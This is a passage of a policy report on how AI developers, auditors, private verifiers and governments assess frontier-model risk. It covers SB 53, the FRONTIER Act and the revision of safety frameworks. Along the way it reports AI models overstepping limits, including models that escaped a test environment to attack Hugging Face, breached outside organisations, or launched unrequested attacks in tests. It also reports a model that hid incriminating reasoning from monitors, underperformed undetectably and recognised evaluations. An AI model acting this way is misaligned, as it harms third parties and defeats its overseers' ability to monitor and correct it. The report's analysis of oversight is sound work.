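California legislators have also proposed a larger role for private verifiers. SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would originally have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. A certificate would have given the developer a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. A verifier's mistake could therefore have left an injured person unable to recover damages from the developer.

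Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would give the public a way to report misconduct. It would not require any developer to hire an auditor, so its practical effect would depend on other laws, such as a future California version of the Illinois audit requirement.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on AI safety. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on safety, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

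The table applies the report's four questions to these arrangements and to the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026. An *independent verification organization* (IVO) is a private body that the government licenses to assess a developer's safety measures.

| Law or proposal | Who writes the criterion | Who makes the determination | Who reviews it | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
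| SB 53, California | The developer | The developer | Nobody routinely; the attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York | The developer, subject to state rules | The developer | A state office may | Civil penalties |
| SB 315, Illinois | The developer | The developer | A yearly compliance auditor, from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
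| SB 813, California (2025 version) | A private verifier, with state approval | The verifier | The attorney general oversees verifiers | The developer has no certificate to use as a defence |
| AB 1405, California (2025 version) | Not specified | Any auditor a developer hires | The state takes complaints about auditors | Nothing for the developer |
| EU rules and Code | The EU in general terms; the developer sets its risk tiers | The developer | The AI Office, which can test the model | Fines, restriction or withdrawal |
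| White House accord | The company | The company | An external auditor and a board committee | No legal penalty |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | The developer, under federal minimum requirements | The developer | A yearly compliance auditor | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | As above, plus Congress's test of benefits against risk | The developer, then an IVO | The Commerce Department | Recommended corrections; an emergency order for imminent risk |

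### How the FRONTIER Act would work

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026. The bill sorts developers into size classes by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years, and each class has all the duties of the smaller ones.

| Developer | Size over the past 36 months | Added duties |
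|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any size, with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations | Transparency reports on new models; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Published safety framework; yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Revenue over $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Adequacy assessment by an IVO at least every six months |

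Because this bill counts spending, a company that earned $100 million and spent $2 billion on AI would be a large developer under it, but not under SB 53.

#### Thresholds and audits

Section 4 leaves the main decisions with the developer, much as SB 53 does. The developer identifies its own risk thresholds, assesses whether a model crosses them and decides whether to release the model or use it internally. It must publish a framework explaining how it does this.

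Section 3 would require a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write federal minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. The bill leaves unclear whether those requirements could include specific thresholds. The Under Secretary could argue that a minimum requirement for a threshold includes a limit on how high it may be. A developer could answer that section 4 refers to the thresholds the developer itself uses, so the government may require a threshold but may not choose the number. The Under Secretary could easily lose that argument because courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

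There may also be a gap in enforcement. Developers face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for violating section 4, but that section does not expressly require them to meet the minimum requirements written under section 3. A court might read the two sections together, but it would be safer for Congress to make the obligation explicit.

The yearly compliance audit is much like the one in Illinois. The developer hires an auditor with no financial interest in the company, and the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with its framework. An honest auditor can still give the developer a perfect report if the threshold is much too high.

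#### What an IVO would judge

Section 5 adds an adequacy assessment for the largest developers. The IVO must decide whether the developer's framework, management, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for the model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both.

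That is a real criterion from Congress, but it allows more risk than many people would expect. Suppose a model should produce $20 billion in benefits, and its only catastrophic risk is an attack that would kill 10,000 people. If an IVO values each life at $13 million, close to the figure US agencies use, the attack would cost $130 billion. The model then passes unless the chance of the attack is above about 15%. The definition doesn't require an IVO to give mass death much more weight than this, though an IVO could choose to and federal rules might require it.

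The test also compares total benefits with total risk, so it may not require a cheap safeguard. If the chance of the attack is 1%, the expected loss is $1.3 billion and the model passes easily. A $10 million safeguard that halved the chance would save $650 million in expected losses, but the test wouldn't require it because the model passes without it. A better test would require any safeguard that reduces expected losses by more than it costs.

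Congress would write the general test, and each IVO would propose its own benchmarks and methods for measuring it when it applied for a licence. The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding that the IVO was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate. If two licensed IVOs used different methods, a developer could choose the one that suited it, because the developer hires the IVO.

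The bill has some good protections against a lenient or captive IVO. The IVO must send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate the final wording before the government sees it. The IVO must also have access to unredacted records, staff and systems. If it concludes that new information invalidates an earlier favourable finding, it must report this within seven days. The Under Secretary can order another assessment at any time, including one to reproduce earlier findings. That would allow something like Gujarat's back-checks, although the bill doesn't require them or guarantee that a different IVO would do them.

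#### When an IVO finds a problem

An unfavourable report does not stop a release. The IVO recommends corrections, and the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do. The IVO has seven days to give its opinion of that response. The developer must send a full account to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the report. It can be fined for failing to respond, blocking access or misleading the government, but section 5 contains no express penalty for having inadequate safeguards or rejecting a recommendation. Section 3 calls for federal rules on when corrective action is required, which could make some corrections mandatory.

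An IVO that can only report and recommend is much less exposed to the private delegation challenges that the horse-racing corporation faces, because the government keeps the power to give orders.

An IVO that missed a danger would be almost immune from lawsuits. If it had a licence when it assessed the model, nobody could sue it for losses from a catastrophic risk, except over a death or serious physical injury caused by its willful misconduct. A company that lost $2 billion in property could not sue, even if the IVO had lied. In a case over a death or injury, the plaintiff would have to prove the willful misconduct and that it caused the harm by clear and convincing evidence. The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from a law that protects makers of emergency vaccines, and an IVO that followed the rules could not be guilty of it.

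Some immunity is easy to justify, because no small verifier could insure itself against a catastrophe costing many billions of dollars. But a cap on damages, instead of near-total immunity, would have kept some pressure on IVOs to be careful. The bill relies mostly on the threat of losing a licence. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence after finding that a model it verified failed the adequacy test, unless the IVO had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored sound advice. Unlike the original SB 813, the bill gives the developer no immunity.

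#### Emergency orders

Section 8 lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An IVO that finds such a risk has 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary, who can also act without a referral.

The Secretary may first issue a provisional order after only a preliminary determination. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order is issued, unless there is no time. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and the developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it by making a new finding each time. Breaking an order can cost $10 million a day, and a person who does so willfully can go to prison for up to ten years.

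The word "imminent" narrows the bill less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a present or impending one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Read literally, these definitions cover a risk that is present today even if the disaster might be years away. Developers would surely argue for a narrower reading, and a court might accept it.

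The section would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. After the universities' experience in 2025, that is a sensible protection against improvised penalties, but it could be dangerous if the Secretary refused to act, because nobody else in the executive branch could act on the same grounds.

#### State laws and the November rewrite

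The sponsors presented the bill as a single national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Section 9 would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that place "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosures, audits or incident reports. That probably covers the main duties in all three state laws, though "new" could limit it to later laws.

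If Section 9 covers existing state laws, a state might be unable to enforce its own rules for some months before the federal duties begin. The section has no delayed start date, but developers would have a year after enactment to publish their frameworks and arrange their first audits. IVO assessments would start even later, up to a year after the first IVO with room for a client got its licence.

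*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill by late November 2026 and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. It would also widen incident reporting and add audits and disclosures for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement.

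Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, which improves the prospects for her version. But H.R. 9925 will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so she will have to introduce a new bill. Overriding only weaker state laws may also cause disputes, because a state law could, for example, be stricter than the federal law about whistleblowers but weaker about audits.

### What would happen to a wrong finding

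Suppose a developer promises stronger safeguards for any model that doubles a novice's success at planning a biological weapon. Its trial finds a 50% improvement, so it releases the model with ordinary safeguards. The true improvement is 140%. The developer underestimated it without anyone lying, because it tested a version that refused many of the questions, and users soon learn how to get around the refusals.

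Under SB 53, an outside researcher might notice the flaw, but only if the published summary described the trial in enough detail. An employee is more likely to raise it. Staff who work on these risks may go to the attorney general if they reasonably believe the company poses a specific and substantial danger, and the company may not punish them for it. The attorney general would then need to show a violation. If the company had promised in its framework to test the model with its refusals switched off, it could be fined for breaking that promise. Otherwise, the company made an honest mistake, and SB 53 gives nobody the power to order a new trial.

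The error would also be unlikely to qualify as a reportable incident. In California, a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or injury, and misuse is reportable only after it has led to a catastrophe.

In Illinois, from 2028, a compliance auditor would read the trial records and could catch a broken promise about refusals, perhaps a year after the release. If the developer had followed a badly designed procedure exactly, the auditor could report full compliance. The auditor might mention the weakness anyway, but the act calls only for recommended improvements that would help the developer comply.

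In the EU, a company that had signed the Code would send its findings to the AI Office, and an outside evaluator might already have repeated the test. The AI Office could run the test properly and require stronger safeguards, but only if it had a reason to doubt a report that looks normal. Those safeguards could also reach Americans, according to an argument Schwab and colleagues describe, because the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself and would cost too much to customise for each market.

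The result under the FRONTIER Act would depend on the developer's size. A large developer would have a compliance auditor with much the same limits as in Illinois. For a very large developer, an IVO could object to the trial's design and ask for access to repeat the trial. The next scheduled report might be six months away, and the developer's response could take another month. If the IVO noticed the error sooner, it would have to report it within a week if the error undermined an earlier favourable finding.

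Even then, the IVO might find the safeguards acceptable, because a model that has crossed the developer's own threshold could still pass the bill's test if its benefits were large enough. The report would have to include the developer's failure to apply its framework correctly, and the government could seek a fine if that failure was a violation. The Secretary could suspend the model only if there were an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill as introduced also has no whistleblower section, although California's protections might survive because section 9 doesn't mention them.

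If the developer had published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), these corrections would come too late because anyone could have kept a copy.

### Developers, private verifiers or the government

Developers know their models best and can change a test within days of finding it out of date. The Under Secretary's first regulations alone could take 180 days, while leading developers release new models every few months. Governments also have trouble hiring people who could earn far more at the companies they would oversee. When California's Legislature passed SB 53, it relied partly on its finding that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, though it also found that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public.

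These are good reasons to let developers design and run tests, but weaker reasons to accept the results without checking them. A developer that gains billions from a release is biased, like the crane maker, and may know little about a catastrophe that has never happened. Delegation can also worsen the shortage of government experts, as it may have at the FAA.

Supporters of private verifiers want expertise without building a large agency. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government sets goals and licenses private regulators that compete to achieve them. Private verifiers can pay higher salaries than an agency can, and different verifiers can try different methods. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors also see IVOs as a way to focus scrutiny on the few companies that matter most and leave smaller ones alone.

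Competition could just as easily reward leniency. Perhaps half a dozen companies would be large enough to need an IVO, so an IVO with two clients might lose half its income by offending one of them. Assigning IVOs at random and paying them centrally would largely remove that pressure, and both would be much easier to arrange for six companies than for the thousands of suppliers in the Defense Department's programme. The bill requires neither, but it does require the Government Accountability Office to report annually on whether there are enough IVOs and whether they are independent. Independent IVOs may be hard to find because many of the people who know how to test these models have worked for the companies that make them.

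Others want the government to set the criterion or approve models itself. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed barring developers from releasing advanced systems unless they took part in a federal testing programme. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for the government to have the power to halt the release of catastrophically risky models.

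The main objections are that officials would be slow, lack expertise and might use their power against companies they disliked. Britain's AI Security Institute is some evidence against the claim about expertise. It tests frontier models and recorded 19 cases of AI agents taking unsanctioned actions across ten evaluation runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. But companies choose which models to submit, and the institute can't compel them to change anything, so its record doesn't show how well a government would handle binding approvals under commercial and political pressure.

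The Commerce Department could set safety criteria without approving every model. It could set a limit for a few dangerous abilities, let developers run the tests, and repeat a random sample of them itself. This would take far fewer staff than approving every model, and officials would have less room for favouritism because the same limit would apply to every developer. But a badly chosen limit would also affect every developer, just as the FAA's assumption that pilots would react within four seconds misled Boeing's engineers.

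## How frontier developers have judged their own models so far

Frontier developers publish most of their determinations in *system cards*, reports on how they tested a new model and what they concluded. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to decide whether GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework. The company published updates as it went, so outsiders can follow most of the steps from the threshold to the release.

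### From threshold to release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards that meet this standard during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it can do either of two things without a person guiding it:

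- find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them
- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when it has only a general goal.

Neither condition gives a number, so if a test shows that a model found three unknown flaws, someone still has to decide whether that amounts to "many" systems.

OpenAI began with automated tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

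These tests started from known flaws, while the threshold concerns unknown ones. OpenAI also ran expert-led trials against a well-defended browser and operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in both and built working attacks. OpenAI concluded that Astra could do this across many well-protected systems. The trials it described covered only one browser and one operating system, so OpenAI seems to have chosen caution where the evidence left some doubt. In its announcement, OpenAI didn't identify the experts or say whether they worked for the company.

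OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, oversees the framework and recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership can override it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and grades developers on safety, recommends in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that OpenAI remove this power. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes a similar process at Anthropic, where a separate internal team criticises the evaluation team's work before it goes to a Responsible Scaling Officer and then to the chief executive, who decides. At both companies, the people who make the final decision are also responsible for the company's revenue.

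On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It paused some training for two weeks after a separate incident in July, and held back one large training run until 28 August while it strengthened its safeguards. On 1 September it announced that Astra was Critical, and it began releasing the model two days later. It limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, which Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported.

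To release a Critical model, OpenAI also had to find that its safeguards were good enough. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. Other safeguards, such as software that monitors conversations, would have to catch the remaining requests, roughly one in twelve. The framework sets no passing score, so OpenAI decided both that the model was dangerous and that the remaining danger was acceptable. The public depends on both decisions equally, but most outside attention went to the first.

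### An outside test of Astra's behaviour

A model this good at hacking could also cause harm without any malicious user, by going beyond the task it was given. OpenAI tested for this by giving its models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its best-aligned model so far, meaning it kept most closely to what people had authorised it to do.

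According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In a full simulation, Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol.

The two results don't contradict each other, because the tests gave the models different incentives to misbehave. The institute also counted completed attacks, so some of the increase may reflect Astra's greater skill rather than a greater tendency to misbehave. But OpenAI's test alone would have given readers far too much confidence. If the institute had not run a different test, nobody outside OpenAI would have had much reason to question the claim.

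OpenAI did publish some bad news about its own models. Its staff and software monitor models partly by reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in this reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform in a test without being detected. OpenAI noted that its findings came largely from tests of this kind, but said it took the trend seriously. The disclosure suggests that OpenAI was not trying only to reassure its customers.

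### Caution without proof

As its models improved, OpenAI became less willing to assume, when in doubt, that they fell below its risk thresholds. It found GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier coding model, very capable in cybersecurity but below High, according to that model's system card. In February 2026, it applied the High safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex despite having no "definitive evidence" that the model had crossed the threshold, according to the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, publicly called it the first OpenAI model to reach High for cybersecurity.

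In late September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is the strongest evidence so far that a developer's own finding can stop a commercial release. No law required OpenAI to make that finding, and a rival could have gained from the delay. The wish to advertise a powerful product may explain some of the publicity around frightening ratings, but it doesn't explain why a company would hold back a product it wanted to sell.

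It also came only weeks after OpenAI described the previous version as its best-aligned model. A favourable finding about one version is therefore weak evidence about the next, even when both have the same name and developer.

### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

SB 53 holds large developers to their own frameworks, so a dispute over what a framework means can become a dispute over whether the developer broke the law. Within days of the launch of GPT-5.3-Codex, The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports both sides.

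The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI broke both its own framework and SB 53 by releasing a model rated High for cyber capability without all the required safeguards. According to the group, the framework required OpenAI to protect against malicious users and against the model itself acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, but OpenAI released the model without the second set of safeguards.

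OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards applied only when High cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified what it meant in the system card. It had concluded that the model lacked this autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. It said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

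Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, didn't think the wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

OpenAI's reply also shows that it treated two gaps in evidence differently. It had no definitive evidence that the model was High in cybersecurity, but applied the safeguards as a precaution. It also had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, yet it took the favourable view there and did not apply the safeguards. A developer can reasonably demand different amounts of evidence for different risks, but it should say so in advance, so that it cannot choose the burden of proof after it knows which one the model can meet.

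Whether OpenAI broke the law depends partly on how a court would read its ambiguous safety framework. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but they may not do the same for a safety framework, which isn't a contract. If they deferred to the developer's reading, SB 53's duty to follow the framework would be much weaker than it looks.

California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation in February. No public finding appears to have followed, so the allegation remains unproven.

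The argument resumed in July, after two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased system, escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They reportedly worked independently for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards for autonomous models were now. Several experts also told Nolan (2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*) that the models seemed to have met the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

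Johnston thought this was the plain reading but acknowledged some room for dispute. The threshold refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws in this attack may not have included the most severe kind. OpenAI didn't tell Nolan whether the models were Critical and said it would publish a report once it finished its review. In September it designated Astra as its first Critical model and said Astra had not taken part in the attack, which implies that it had not rated either July model Critical. The announcement didn't explain why it treated the models differently. The July models had attacked a real company, so an outsider could fairly ask why their performance counted for less than Astra's in a controlled trial.

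### Which of Anthropic's findings outsiders checked

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has checked some of Anthropic's findings, but its role has varied. Anthropic (2025) published a pilot report on whether its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage its users or developer. METR and an internal Anthropic team whose job is to challenge such conclusions each reviewed the report, and Anthropic published both reviews. METR's review was much closer to an adequacy assessment than to a compliance audit, because METR could question the reasoning as well as the procedure.

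But no decision depended on the report's conclusion. Anthropic had already decided that Opus 4 was below the threshold that would require such a report, and it finished this one in late October, five months after releasing the model. In February 2026, Anthropic planned to publish the sabotage report for Opus 4.6 shortly after the model's launch. It gave the unredacted text to its internal reviewers and promised it to some external ones. A review after launch can catch an error and improve the next decision, but users already have the model by then.

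METR's later work included its own tests. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, Anthropic linked METR's testing to its own finding about how far the model could automate AI research. In September's card for the 5.1 versions, Anthropic again reported that METR's results were consistent with one of its own assessments, but the card's comparison of cyber abilities came from Anthropic's internal test suite. An outside organisation named in a system card may therefore have checked only some of the findings.

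Some of the hardest findings depend on judgement. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" in chemical and biological weapons work, but that it remained below the threshold for novel weapons. A multiple-choice test can't show whether an expert group needs significant help or could build something new with it.

Anthropic has also judged models by comparing them with models it had already assessed. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, relied on the model being no more capable overall than Fable 5. Anthropic had rated Fable 5's alignment risk, the risk of catastrophic harm from the model's own misbehaviour, as "very low", and it found no new cause for concern in Opus 5. Comparison saves a lot of work and is reasonable when the older assessment is sound, but any mistake in that assessment carries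 over to the newer one. This was part of the problem with Boeing's hazard assessment.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models, including Mythos 5, had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). By September, it had raised its estimate of alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing the incident disclosures as the reason.

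Anthropic deserves some credit for making its own rating less favourable. But at least some evidence against the June rating may already have existed when Anthropic published it, even if nobody there had recognised it. The public learned of the breaches up to three months after they began, and until then anyone relying on the system card had the more reassuring rating.

### Changing the criteria

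A developer can also avoid an unfavourable determination by changing the criterion. Anthropic once pledged in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026 and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

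The argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops alone, a careless one may take the lead, leaving the world no safer. That may well be true, but every developer can say the same about its rivals, and if they all do, none of them has committed to stopping. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute's report suggests that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have put a lasting alternative in place.

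Developers haven't simply become less cautious as their pledges weakened, though. OpenAI paused training in August 2026, after the institute had criticised its weaker pledges. It was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework at the time because its models were nearing the top threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The framework probably did need rewriting, since it was written before anyone had seen such a model, but it is still uncomfortable for a company to revise its own limits just as its product reaches them.

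*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) provides the best evidence on how often developers loosen their frameworks. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks, divided them into individual commitments and traced each commitment from one version to the next. He counted a change as material if it altered, for example, what the commitment covered, when it applied or how strongly it bound the company. He also checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn about the change.

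Across twelve revisions at seven companies, 230 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened, removed or relocated them. That percentage excludes the 173 new commitments the companies added. In the eight revisions that came with an account of the changes, 64% of all material changes were "silent" on a strict test, meaning the company hadn't identified both the commitment and how it had changed. On a more lenient test, which accepted a mention of the general type of commitment, 30% were silent.

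| Revision | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Silent, strict test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI, beta to version 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta, version 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |

Anthropic's February revision was the largest of the company's revisions that Zhu traced. Anthropic explained at length why it made the main change, which loosened its commitments to act alone. But it didn't mention some other changes, such as dropping a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic had published a marked-up copy showing every edit for five of its seven revisions, but not for this one.

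A small change in wording can make a threshold much harder to test. Google DeepMind had a threshold for models that substantially speed up AI research, "(e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". It replaced this with a comparison to "historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its thresholds. Someone could at least try to measure whether research was moving twice as fast as in 2020 to 2024. The new wording gives no number, and its baseline may rise as recent, faster years become part of history.

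On the strict test, companies also didn't mention the change in 70% of cases where they weakened a commitment, compared with 52% where they strengthened one. Zhu doesn't claim that the companies meant to hide anything, because the people who write these announcements may just be more interested in what they have added.

Zhu's figures have some weaknesses. Claude models did much of the initial classification, and no other person classified the changes independently. Other Claude models largely agreed with him about which changes were material and in which direction they went, but agreed less about whether a company had announced them. The counts also depend on how finely he divided each document. When he grouped commitments by section, the strict rate fell from 64% to 49%. The counts also treat all material changes equally, so ending a pledge to pause counts the same as narrowing a reporting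 duty.

SB 53 hasn't obviously reduced silent changes. On the strict test, 60% of changes were silent in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in the five afterwards, but eight revisions are too few to tell whether it made any difference. The law requires only that a company justify a material modification, which it can do without listing what it changed. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction. This would take them little work, since they must already know what they edited.

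### Grading the companies

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

A company that copied the best practice any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion would have scored 54%, so most of them could do much better without inventing new practices, even if it may be unfair to hold a young industry to the standards of nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable meaning. Two months before Anthropic tied its pause to its competitors' progress, Stelling and colleagues also warned that companies that measure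 risk relative to their competitors could lower their standards together.

These scores cover what companies had written, not what they did. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index is broader, covering nine companies and 37 indicators in areas such as risk assessment, governance and current harms. It uses public evidence and a company survey up to 3 June. Seven experts graded the companies, and the institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 points. According to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

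The experts chose their own weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much they disagreed. One of the seven, Sneha Revanur, is president of Encode, whose general counsel publicly disputed OpenAI's account of GPT-5.3-Codex. At least one panelist therefore had a stake in these arguments, though that doesn't make her grades wrong.

Rost's more theoretical *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates six ways of governing AI on qualities such as legitimacy and accountability, and ranks frontier developers' voluntary commitments as the weakest institutional design of the six. Rost was the only rater and describes his conclusions as hypotheses. All of these ratings are more useful for finding missing promises than for learning whether a company kept the ones it made. None replaces an auditor who can compare a framework with the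 internal records of a particular release.

### The mistakes that nobody sees

A cautious determination attracts attention because the developer announces it, adds safeguards or delays a product, while a wrongly favourable one usually looks like any other launch. Suppose developers assess 50 models, ten of which are above a dangerous threshold, and correctly identify seven of those ten. The public sees seven cautious findings, but nothing in the system cards distinguishes the three missed models from the 40 that were below the threshold.

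If developers had caught only four of the ten dangerous models, the public would have seen four cautious findings and might have concluded that fewer models were dangerous. So OpenAI's treatment of Astra is good evidence that the company will sometimes make a costly finding against its own product, but that treatment is no basis for estimating how many dangerous models OpenAI or anyone else has missed.

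Models that behave differently under test make such misses more likely. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 could often distinguish an evaluation from real use, even when its reasoning didn't mention this. In thezvi's second article on *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agreed with the company that this hadn't yet distorted its results much, but expected later models to get better at detecting evaluations. If a model can detect a test, repeating the developer's test may only repeat the developer's mistake, so a reviewer would need to design a different one.

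An accident, a worried employee or an outside test can still reveal a danger that a developer missed. The 2026 incidents led Anthropic to change a rating, but only after its models had breached other organisations' systems. To find errors earlier, outsiders would have to retest some of the models that developers rated below their thresholds, because retesting a model already rated Critical, such as OpenAI's Astra, could not reveal a Critical model that the developer had missed.

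## Funding conditions in AI policy

The federal government has tried to use funding conditions to influence both the states that regulate AI and the companies that build it. States depend on federal grants, and the conditions aimed at them so far would weaken AI rules. The largest developers depend much less on public money, and the conditions aimed at them have pushed toward both weaker and stricter rules.

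### Broadband money and state AI laws

In 2021 Congress set aside $42.45 billion for the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which pays states to bring internet service to places without it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, runs it. BEAD is unrelated to AI, but it was a tempting source of leverage over states because it was large and still mostly unspent in 2025.

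In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate was using a procedure that lets a simple majority pass budget measures but not ordinary regulation, so Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a funding condition. In a later version, a state would have had to stop enforcing its AI laws if it wanted part of a new $500 million for AI infrastructure, paid through the federal broadband program BEAD. The new money averaged only $10 million a state, but critics feared that the wording also put existing BEAD money at risk.

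The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, on a motion from Senator Marsha Blackburn, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The margin makes the opposition look larger than it was, because Cruz himself voted for removal after a compromise collapsed.

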